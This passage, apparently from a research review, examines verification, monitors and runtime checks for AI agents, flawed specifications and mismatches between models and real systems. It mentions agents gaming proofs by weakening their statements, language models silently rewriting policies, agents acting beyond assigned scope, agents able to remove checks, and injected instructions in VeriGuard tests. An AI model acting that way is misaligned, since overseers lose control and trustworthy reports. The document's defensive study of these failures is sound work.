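On the retail tasks, the plans seem to have helped mainly by getting the agent to act. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards made 11 tool calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then passed the customer to a person. Across all the tasks that needed a database change, the model made the expected change in 57% without safeguards and 100% under Soteria. The alternatives to Soteria had only the tools and the written policy, apparently without the prepared sub-plans, so some of Soteria's advantage may come from good instructions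 rather than from proofs.

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With plan verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plan made little difference on its own, because the agent could still depart from it. The monitor removed the violations and brought the largest gain in safe success. No version combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so the results don't show whether the proof helps an agent recover after the monitor blocks an action.

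The main results come from a single run of each task. The researchers also repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still broke about four rules per run, while Soteria broke none.

Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it makes a new plan each time the customer writes. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards. On Toolathlon, where Soteria plans only once, it cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent. But if violations are ignored, it completed only 18.6% of those tasks, compared with 30.2% for the unguarded agent.

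### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues report a much more discouraging result. They ran 2,970 conversations on τ-bench with two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The agent acted directly in some conversations, while in others a verifier first judged each action and could reject it with a reason, and the agent had up to three attempts. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, so the study did not test formal checking.

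The verifier stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). The agents rarely found a permitted way to continue after a rejection, and many of the remaining violations involved data that had no proper source.

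The language models were poor at these tasks even without a verifier, when their safe success rate was only 0 to 2.6%. Adding the verifier didn't lower that rate in any setting. Ignoring violations, the agents succeeded in 18.7% of conversations where the verifier rejected an action but no tool returned an error, and in 21.3% of those with neither rejections nor tool errors.

The 94% is also hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where a later audit found violations in about 94% of the conversations, counting those with and without a verifier together. Both figures can be right only if the verifier and the audit counted different things as violations. The first figure is therefore not evidence that such a verifier would stop 94% of the mistakes that matter to a shop.

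### Does a permitted alternative help?

Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's better result to the fact that it produces a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden call. This can't fully explain the contrast with the verifier-tax study, because the agents in that study were also given a reason and could try again. Agent-C also differs in that its checker is formal, many of its tests used stronger language models, and its rule for identifying customers, as printed, doesn't require checking where the customer's details came from, whereas the audit did check this.

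The strength of the language model doesn't fully explain the results either. Qwen3-32B is not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, but its safe success rate on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Agent-C and reached 37.4% with AgentSpec.

VeriGuard offers a cleaner test, because Miculicich and colleagues kept the policy and the language model the same and changed only the response to a violation:

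| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Do this and also block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

Telling the agent what was wrong raised task completion from 44.6% to 63.3%. Most of the increase came from attacks in which the harmful instruction is part of the user's own request, where completion rose from 0.3% to 50.5%. For the other three kinds of attack, it rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. An explanation seems to matter most when the agent would not otherwise know how to continue. But some agents took the harmful action when nothing blocked it, so the shop needs both a block and an explanation. Its payment service should answer "the manager approved only €80" rather than "request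 denied".

### How certain are these findings?

In their 2026 systematic review, Dantas and colleagues assessed the evidence for the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use to rate how far a claim can be trusted. Seven claims received the lowest grade, "very low", two received "moderate" and none received "high". A "very low" grade means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. The verifier tax, for example, comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

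Agent-C, Soteria and the verifier-tax study also rely heavily on the same kind of test, in which simulated customers ask an airline or a shop for help. These tasks have short written policies and a database that shows whether the agent succeeded. An office assistant with dozens of tools has neither, so the results may not apply to it.

The review also has weaknesses. It was a rapid review with no registered protocol, and one person did the original screening in May 2026. The authors didn't keep the individual screening records, so in September they repeated the searches and three of them screened the results. The three agreed on 32 of 37 records, which suggests they applied the criteria fairly consistently.

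But the second search found only 13 of the 38 studies in the review, and all three authors would now exclude three of those. It also found ten studies that were already available in May and that all three would have included. Two of them describe GuardAgent and AGrail, which Miculicich and colleagues compared with VeriGuard on access-control tests. AGrail, which has a language model do the checking, was right in 98.4% of cases on one of these tests, compared with 95.1% for VeriGuard using the same language model. The review is therefore a better guide to how thin the evidence is than to which method works best.

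## Who writes the specification, and how can its errors be found?

The "Deploy approval" policy that Xavier and colleagues publish with Agentproof lets software go live before anyone has approved it, which shows how easily a specification can go wrong. They base the policy on the change-management criteria of SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies. In their notation it reads

`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

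F stands for "eventually", so the rule requires an approval after every deployment. They presumably meant that nobody may deploy before an approval, which has the same form as the shop's payment rule:

(¬deploy) W approve

Three short runs show the difference:

| Run | Rule as written | Agentproof's automaton for it | Rule presumably meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | broken | passes | satisfied |
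| deploy, approve | satisfied | passes | broken |
| deploy | broken | passes | broken |

The written rule even rejects the intended run, because no approval follows the deployment. The automaton is more lenient than the formula because it reports a violation only when a second deployment comes before an approval. A single deployment that nobody approves therefore also passes.

Agentproof's notation can't directly express the intended rule, because it allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether and can't refer to the past. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fit the notation, but they concede that the notation's designers were unlikely to propose rules that didn't fit. Someone may also have altered a rule to make it fit. Agentproof can still catch a missing approval by separately searching for paths that avoid every human step, but a developer who trusted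 "Deploy approval" might not run that search.

### Missing requirements and empty conditions

"Deploy approval" is a wrong formula for a sensible requirement, but often the formula is right and another requirement is missing. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) had a coding agent write a small inventory program together with formal models and a proof. His rule was that stock must never become negative, but he points out that a program that refuses every reservation satisfies it. He also needs to require that customers can reserve available stock, that each successful reservation uses one item, and that two callers can't both get the last one.

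Even a very strong property can leave out the purpose of a program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. But a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the same property without compressing anything, so the project needs benchmarks to show that its program is useful.

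A rule can also hold because its condition never arises. Suppose the shop forbids payment whenever the fraud check returns "suspect", but the fraud service returns "suspicious" instead. Every workflow then satisfies the rule, even one that pays whenever the check returns "suspicious".

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The researchers gave Kimina, a language model that translates mathematics into Lean, a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Kimina's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

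Software can often find this kind of error by searching for a case that meets the condition. A model checker would find no run in which the fraud service returns "suspect", and the developer would notice the wrong word. A missing requirement is much harder to find automatically, because nothing in the specification refers to it.

### Robodebt

A policy can also be wrong even when the formula matches it exactly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated an Australian programme that automatically demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. The commission wrote that the programme, which ran from 2015 to November 2019, "neither produced accurate results nor complied" with the law on calculating income.

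The law required officials to calculate benefits from a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme took income figures from the tax office and assumed that people had earned the money evenly over the period. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working and receives benefits for the other 13. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, averaging shows an overpayment of $200 in each fortnight on benefits, or $2,600 in total, although she owes nothing. An expert who reported to the Commission notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

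Robodebt's automation was "extremely rigid" and would apply the coded rules until people changed them, according to the Commission's report, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. If someone had formally specified fortnightly income as annual income divided by 26, a proof could have confirmed that the software did this division correctly for every recipient.

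People in government had good reason to doubt the rule before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. Also in 2014, a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to ministers didn't mention averaging and stated that the calculation of income would not change.

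The Commission considered averaging legitimate if other evidence showed that the result reflected actual income, for instance if the recipient confirmed a regular wage. The rule lacked this condition, which would have been easy to write down.

A formal specification would have contained the division by 26, and an outside expert who read it could have objected. But most ministers would not read a formula, and officials who left averaging out of the proposal might not have shown them one. The Commission recommended opening the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. Such a review would have been more useful than a proof that the software followed the rules. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts that it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

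### From prose to formal notation

Language models can now translate a written policy into formal notation in seconds. Planetarium, an early benchmark from 2024, measured how well they translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), where a problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. GPT-4o's translations were valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model's were correct 34.2% of the time. If the description says "put block A on block B" and the translation puts B on A, a planner will accept the problem and solve the wrong task.

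Dantas and colleagues use the two figures for correct translations to argue that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Both figures come from language models that are now old. Tolmach and Klaus collect some newer results, which the table shows next to GPT-4o's:

| Task | Well formed | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems in PDDL (GPT-4o, 2024) | 96.1% | 24.8% |
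| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean (an AI agent, 2026) | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| TLA+ models of existing software (frontier language models, 2026) | nearly 100% | about 46% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show how much language models have improved, and the last row covers models of program code rather than translations of prose. But in each case, a check of the notation alone would have accepted many wrong results. The error rate in Lean4Agent's annotations is much lower, at about 2.5%, perhaps because each annotation describes only one short step.

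Some planning benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the shop's situation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. The researchers chose the goals so that PDDL can't express half of them. This matters for rules like "Deploy approval", because a good translator should report that a requirement doesn't fit the notation instead of writing the nearest formula that does.

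*PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three standard planning domains and supplies the action definitions. In *PDDLCoder*'s own test, the language model must also work out each action's preconditions and effects, and the researchers then execute the resulting plan in a simulated environment. The shop would face this harder task, since nobody has formally described what its refund tools do.

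It is also hard to tell whether a translation is right. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests six planning domains, but it can check whether two problems mean the same thing in only three of them and compares the problems' structure in the rest. Both comparisons require a correct reference answer, which an organization that needs the translation wouldn't already have.

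### AI-written models in late 2026

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported an experiment with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events). Lorica stresses that this does not prove the whole toolkit correct. The figure comes from an Anthropic employee, and it counts proposed fixes, not false warnings.

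AI-written models are safer to use for finding bugs than for ruling them out. A developer can check a model's counterexample against the real code to see whether the bug exists. If the model is wrong, the developer loses some time. But when a proof succeeds, the developer has no particular fault to check, so a wrong model can go unnoticed.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how this can happen. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the part of the Etcd database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The published Raft model is well known, so Claude could produce something plausible without describing the actual program. Similarly, a shop that asked for a formal model of its refund workflow might get back a model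 of a typical one.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the difficulty has moved from proof to specification, along with modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and benefits if customers believe they still need experts. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. A language model can search for a proof and use Lean to check whether it has found one, but no program can check whether the manager wanted the rule. Lorica reports that Leo de Moura, who created Lean, also expects engineers to spend more of their effort writing and reviewing specifications.

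Specification was already difficult, so it may be an exaggeration to say that the difficulty has "moved" there. The teams in Massachusetts spent about as much effort on the rules for transfusion and chemotherapy as on describing the processes. When proofs take less effort, specification becomes a larger share of the work, even if it is no harder than before.

Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof can succeed by weakening the statement it has to prove. The shop should therefore keep the approved rules in a file that the proving agent can't change.

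### Asking the people who do the work

Many requirements aren't written down. In *Property Specification, Process Verification, and Reporting*, Mrasek, Mülle and colleagues (2015) studied the workflows that Audi used to test and configure new cars. Knowledge of the rules was scattered among employees in different departments, and some of it existed only in the minds of the workflow designers. The researchers studied existing workflows, worked with the engineers and watched them design new workflows.

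They found that a few templates covered most rules. Three of them concern the order of two tasks, A and B:

- If A occurs, B must occur before it.
- If both occur, B must come first, but B may be missing.
- If A occurs, B must occur after it.

If A is deployment and B is approval, the first template gives the rule that Xavier and colleagues presumably meant, and the third gives the rule they wrote. An engineer who sees all three side by side is less likely to choose the wrong one, but may still be tempted by the second, which would allow a deployment that nobody approves.

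Mrasek and colleagues also mention a method in which the person writing the specification works through a tree of questions. For the shop, these might include "Can one approval cover two payments?" and "Does changing the amount cancel the approval?" A manager can answer both without knowing formal logic, and answering the second would reveal the problem of the edited amount.

At Audi, software filled in the templates from a database about the cars, their components and the test stations. It found serious faults, such as deadlocks, in about 23% of 60 new or modified workflows. The researchers traced many of the false alarms that users complained about to outdated specification documents, and blamed missed faults on rules that nobody had specified yet. Missed faults usually cost more than false alarms, because a missed fault could stop the production line, while an engineer could dismiss a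 false alarm fairly quickly.

Interviews need checking too, since the first description of the Massachusetts chemotherapy process missed dozens of steps. The Robodebt Commission recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes. Staff who deal with irregular incomes every day could have produced the student's case in a few minutes. But interviews can only inform the people in charge and don't force anyone to change a policy.

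### Trying out the rules

Once someone has written a rule, the shop can translate it back into plain English. A manager may not notice that `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` puts approval after deployment, but will easily see the mistake in "After every deployment, an approval must eventually follow." A fixed program or a person who hasn't seen the original request should do the translation. A language model that knows what the rule was supposed to mean may describe the intended rule instead of the written one, which would hide the error.

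Managers can also judge example runs. The shop shows the manager "deploy, approve" and "approve, deploy" and asks which should be allowed. Given two candidate formulas, a program can combine their automata and search for a short run that one accepts and the other rejects. The manager's answer then eliminates at least one formula. The developer should keep the answered examples as tests, so that a later edit to the rule can't reverse a decision unnoticed. This method works less well for finding missing requirements. If neither formula mentions the amount, nothing directs the search toward a run in which the amount changes.

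Deliberately damaging the model can reveal such gaps. The developer makes a copy of the refund workflow, introduces a fault and runs the check again. If the check still passes, the specification doesn't forbid that fault. With only the rule "no payment before approval", the results would be:

| Change to the workflow | Does the check notice? |
|---|---|
| Pay small refunds without asking the manager | Yes |
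| Pay twice after one approval | No |
| Let the agent change the amount after the approval | No |
| Refuse every request, even approved ones | No |
| Send the customer an extra email | No |

The second, third and fourth changes each point to a missing rule. The fifth is probably harmless, so someone who knows the business has to decide which undetected changes matter. A program can generate many of these changes by removing steps, swapping them or adding arrows. Damaging the rules' conditions also helps. If changing "suspect" to any other word makes no difference to the result, the condition may never arise.

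FaithformBench tests translators in a similar way, by giving them false statements. The shop could write the false policy "pay first, then ask the manager" and have its language model translate it. If the model returns the usual rule that approval comes before payment, it is silently correcting what people write. Tolmach and Klaus report that all the fine-tuned translators tested on FaithformBench did this, and that the ones best at translating correct statements did it most.

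### A second specification

None of these tests helps much if the person judging the results misunderstands the policy. The shop can reduce this risk by having two people separately write specifications from the same source, then comparing them with automata or an SMT solver. Any case where the two specifications differ goes to the manager. If one person let an approval cover any later amount and the other required the exact amount, the comparison would turn up a case where the manager approved €80 and the shop paid €800. If both made the same mistake, the comparison would miss it.

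AI makes a second specification easy to produce, but it may not be independent of the first. Eisele warns that when one agent writes the code, the model and the theorem, all three may contain the same misunderstanding. Using a different language model would be better, but the widespread silent corrections suggest that different models can share the same weakness. Review by a language model isn't a safe substitute either. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of program specifications in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the failures. For rules about money or medical treatment, at least one version should come from a person who works from the law or the written policy and hasn't seen the AI's draft.

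For Robodebt, one author could have written a specification from the law and the other from the proposed calculation. Comparing the two would immediately have turned up a case like the student's, with a debt under one specification and none under the other. But the departments had already received much the same warning from the lawyer and the manual analysis, and the scheme went ahead. A second specification protects people only if someone has the authority to stop the workflow until the disagreement is settled.

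## How far does a verified model match the system that runs?

Even if the shop has settled its rules with the manager, two people have specified them independently, and the proof succeeds, an unapproved refund can still go out. The proof applies to a model, but refunds are paid through a real payment service. Proving more about the same model won't rule this out. The shop can list the proof's assumptions, test them separately, and compare records of real refunds with the model.

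### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about the refund workflow relies on five assumptions:

- The model matches the software it describes.
- Each tool does what its description says.
- The world changes only in the ways the model allows.
- The checker itself works.
- Every action goes through the checked route.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* describes two errors in Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a program that keeps groups of servers coordinated. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. In Claude's model, servers keep the old votes too, so the model enters states that the real program never reaches. The model also makes servers ignore messages from a later voting round, whereas real servers catch up with that round and then process the message. Leaving out real behaviour is more dangerous than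 adding unreal behaviour, because a check can't find a fault in states that the model never enters, while extra states mostly cause false alarms. Coding agents that can explore the whole program do better, and SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent built for this task, gets full marks for conformance on the same benchmark.

Tools can behave in ways that their descriptions leave out. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Chapar, which stores data on several servers, used a standard library to send messages between them. When a message was too long for a network packet, the library reported an error but kept the beginning of the message and could attach it to the next one. The library's documentation didn't mention this behavior, which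 could lead the receiving server to store data that no client had sent. The shop would have a similar problem if its payment service reported an error after sending the money.

Chapar's algorithms also assumed a reliable network, but the protocol Chapar used can deliver a message twice. A server that received a duplicate of an old update would reapply it and overwrite newer data.

IronFleet's build tool passed every program, correct or not, when the verifier's underlying SMT solver crashed. The verifier reported no errors in one message and the crash in another, and the build tool checked only the first. This could easily happen because the developers had packaged the solver with incompatible libraries that stopped it from starting. A simple precaution is to test the checker on a workflow it should reject, such as one that pays without approval, before relying on it for the real one.

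The system being checked also must not be able to change the checker. Xavier and colleagues assume that an attacker can edit the workflow files but not the build system that runs Agentproof. A coding agent with permission to change both could remove the check.

Finally, an action may bypass the checked route, as the deletion command at PocketOS did. A forbidden command can also be contained in a permitted one. Verdi's server treated line breaks as the end of a command, even when they were part of a client's data, so a single request could make the server execute a second command. A checker that classified the request as a single harmless command would have let both through. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had assigned them, and no workflow proof covers such actions unless something enforces those limits.

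### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. They found none there, but 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Servers crash, lose data or return wrong answers |
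| Verification tools | 3 | A faulty program passes, or the check can't run |
| Specifications | 2 | A faulty program passes |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code generated automatically from the proved part. When another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory, which the proof didn't cover. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

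One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose program discarded duplicate requests although its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but it would matter a great deal to a shop that expected each request to run exactly once.

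For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems are larger, do much more and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in all three proved systems is good evidence that proofs work for the parts of a system they cover. A bug can survive in those parts only if a flaw in the specification or the checker happens to hide it.

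Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers didn't study the operating system or the hardware, so they may have missed bugs there. But the places where they found bugs typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, which developers can test thoroughly, and the researchers' own test tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The shop should therefore concentrate its tests on the code that turns an approved refund into a request to the payment service.

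### The Facebook outage of 2021

On 4 October 2021 a faulty checker helped take all of Facebook's services offline. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command instead cut every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

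Another safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook's machines. If a name server can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as unhealthy and stops advertising its address. With the whole backbone down, all the name servers did this at once, so nobody could reach them even though they were still working. As in the DynamoDB outage four years later, the machines were there but couldn't be found by name.

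Each name server followed its rule correctly. The rule looks sensible in a model where only one site can lose its connection, because the other sites take over. A model in which the whole backbone can fail would show a state where no name server answers, but someone would have to think of including that failure. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre or an entire region, but says it had never rehearsed the loss of its backbone.

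The engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because their normal and backup access were both down. Many of their internal tools also depended on the name servers. They had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The rehearsals did help afterwards, when a sudden return of traffic might have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes.

Nobody outside Facebook can say whether formal verification would have stopped the command. Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command, tool and bug are uncertain, and a spokesman told the magazine that Facebook had nothing to add. Facebook also doesn't say what methods the audit tool used. But a verified policy checker can also have a bug, so the shop shouldn't make it the only barrier. A daily payment limit at the bank would cap the loss even if the checker failed, because the two wouldn't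 share code.

### Replaying a refund log

The shop can replay its log on the workflow net to find out how often real refunds depart from the model. Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst described this method, called token replay, in 2008. A program reads the events of one refund and fires the matching transitions. If a transition needs a token that isn't there, the program adds it, counts it as missing and continues.

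The program counts the tokens produced (*p*), consumed (*c*), missing (*m*) and remaining at the end (*r*). The first token in *start* counts as produced, and removing one token from *end* counts as consumed. The fitness of the refund is

*f* = ½(1 − *m*/*c*) + ½(1 − *r*/*p*)

A refund that follows the net exactly has a fitness of 1. Missing tokens lower the score when a step happened without its prerequisites, and remaining tokens lower it when work was left undone.

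To shorten the example, let "pay" take its tokens directly from *checked* and *decided*, without a separate join. Suppose the log contains "receive, check, pay", with no decision by the manager:

| Event | Tokens afterwards | *p* | *c* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | *start* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Receive | *to check*, *to decide* | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Check | *checked*, *to decide* | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pay | *end*, *to decide* | 5 | 4 | 1 |
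| Finish | *to decide* | 5 | 5 | 1 |

"Pay" needed a token in *decided*, so the program added one. The token in *to decide* remains at the end, so *r* = 1. The fitness is ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.80.

Now suppose the log contains 100 refunds. Of these, 97 are correct, one skips the manager, one asks the manager only after paying, and one pays twice:

| Recorded events | *p* | *c* | *m* | *r* | Fitness |
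|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive, check, decide, pay | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| receive, check, pay | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| receive, check, pay, decide | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| receive, check, decide, pay, pay | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All 100 refunds | 600 | 601 | 4 | 3 | 0.994 |

The fitness of the whole log, calculated from the totals, is 99.4%, even though three refunds in a hundred broke the rules. The score would be the same whether each of the three was for €5 or €50,000. Fitness is useful for noticing that a process has begun to drift, but the shop still has to look at every refund that doesn't fit.

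Token replay may also describe a deviation clumsily, because it makes repairs one event at a time. A newer method, alignment, searches for the permitted run closest to the recorded one. For the refund paid twice, alignment reports one extra event, the second payment, whereas token replay reports two missing tokens and one left over.

Neither method can detect an event that nobody recorded. If an agent reached the payment service directly with a stray access token, the workflow's log might look perfect. The shop should also compare the log with its bank statements.

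### Comparing program runs with a TLA+ model

Token replay suits a diagram with named steps. For programs with many variables, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe a similar method called trace validation. Developers add a few lines to the program so that it records its steps and the changes to its data. The model checker TLC then searches the TLA+ model for a run that matches the record. If *S* is the set of runs that the model allows and *T* is the set of runs consistent with the record, the program's run passes when

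*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

*T* can contain many runs, because the record may leave out some variables and TLC tries possible values for them. Leaving out too much makes the search slow and the result unreliable. In one example with 16 participants, TLC examined 91 states when the record was complete and about 557,000 when it contained only the names of the steps, even with the faster of two search methods. A record that contained only the number of steps would pass if the model allowed any run of that length.

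The method works well on a mistake the shop could also make. Suppose a coordinator may complete a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. To save effort, the programmer counts the ready messages instead of recording who sent them. If one participant repeats its message after a delay, the coordinator counts it twice and goes ahead too early. Refund software that requires two managers' approval would have the same fault if it counted approvals instead of managers.

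Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they tried, though not every mismatch was a bug. One model was too strict because it forbade a harmless message the program could send itself. In other cases, the program did in one step what the model did in two, so the developers had to adjust the records or the model before they could learn anything from the comparison.

Microsoft applied trace validation to the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies a tamper-proof record-keeping service in its cloud. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) write in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that they had not been confident until then that their model matched the code. Different people had worked on the model and the code. The team had fixed faults that existed only in the model, and the code contained bugs that no check of the model could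 find.

In one mismatch, the model and the code differed in how they updated the number a leading server uses to track how much data another server has copied. When the other server rejected a message, the model left this number unchanged, but the code could lower it. After the team changed one line of the model to match the code, a simulation of the model found a 34-state sequence that led to a violation. A test on the real program confirmed that the leader could treat data as safely copied when it wasn't, an error that checking the original model could not have found.

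Trace validation, model checking and ordinary tests together revealed six serious bugs in the protocol that keeps CCF's copies consistent, and the team fixed them all before they affected any customer. Existing tests had triggered one of the bugs but passed because they didn't check for it. Trace validation revealed that bug by comparing every recorded state with the model.

Getting most of the records to match the first model took about two engineer-months, partly because the team had to extend TLC. A second, simpler model took about one engineer-week. The comparison now runs automatically as CCF's developers change the code, which matters because they merge an average of 16 changes a week. Davis, in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, also worries about specifications and code diverging as both evolve. MongoDB's engineers tried trace validation in 2020 and, according to Cirstea and colleagues,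 found a real bug but struggled to record the program's state consistently.

Tolmach and Klaus suggest an easier check for models that a computer can execute. A program generates many inputs, runs both the model and the real software on them, and compares the results. The shop could do this with thousands of invented refund requests and a test version of the payment service.

All these comparisons cover only what happened in the recorded runs. SIGOPS describes a test that produced no result for one of a program's operations because no run had used it. But trace validation and model checking partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Real runs can show that the model describes each kind of step correctly, and the model checker can then combine those steps in rare orders that no recorded run contains.

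### Work as imagined and work as done

When a log doesn't match the model, the model may need correcting. Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, which is how managers and written procedures describe a job, from work as done, which is how people do it. The two differ because procedures leave out interruptions, missing information and shortages, and people adapt to these. For example, if blood doesn't arrive, a nurse may depart from the procedure and phone the blood bank to get it.

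Such habits can hide a fault for years. The first bug that model checking found in CCF could have let two servers lead at once if operators replaced several servers together. It did no harm because the operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time. The design permitted larger changes, so an AI agent that took over this job and followed the design could have triggered the bug right away.

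Work as done can also be worse than the log suggests. If the manager approves forty refunds in one minute, the manager can't have read the requests, but every refund still has a fitness of 1 because each payment follows an approval. The times in the log would reveal the problem, but the workflow net doesn't include time.

Before handing refunds to an agent, the shop should replay its human staff's log against the model and ask them about each common deviation. If staff skip the fraud check for exchanges because no money leaves the shop, the model probably needs another branch, but if they skip it because the fraud-check service is slow, the shop needs a faster service.

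### Can a model of the world be good enough?

A refund workflow is a fairly closed system, since the shop controls most of the software in it. Researchers disagree about whether similar proofs could make powerful AI systems safe in the open world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The proof might limit the probability of harm rather than show that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a good enough world model would make strong guarantees possible.

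In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof gives certainty about symbols, but gives certainty about the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For the dangers that worry people most, he thinks the world is too complicated to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure its present state precisely enough to start the calculation. For example, proving that a hospital's agent never orders a drug without a doctor's signature requires a model of the ordering system, but proving that the agent never harms a patient requires a model of the patient.

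One reply is that a useful model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. The refund model doesn't predict the manager's answer, and the proof holds whatever the answer is. Engineers design a bridge for a maximum load without knowing which lorries will cross it. This works if someone can justify the range of possibilities the model allows. Chapar's model left out repeated messages, although the network it used is well known for them. A model that covered every possible human behaviour might allow so many possibilities that hardly any action could be proved safe.

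Supporters can also reply that the AI doesn't need access to the open world. It could be limited to actions whose effects someone can model, with a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when events depart from the model. That answers much of Dickson's objection for the shop, which can stop paying refunds until someone has investigated. It works less well for an agent that negotiates with people or advises doctors, because the effects of its words are hard to model and there may be no safe way to stop halfway.

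Dickson's argument seems stronger for open environments, at least for now. Fonseca and colleagues found wrong assumptions about ordinary networks or disks in two of three small systems, all built by verification experts. Their results also support part of Dalrymple's case, since the proofs held within the scope the developers set.

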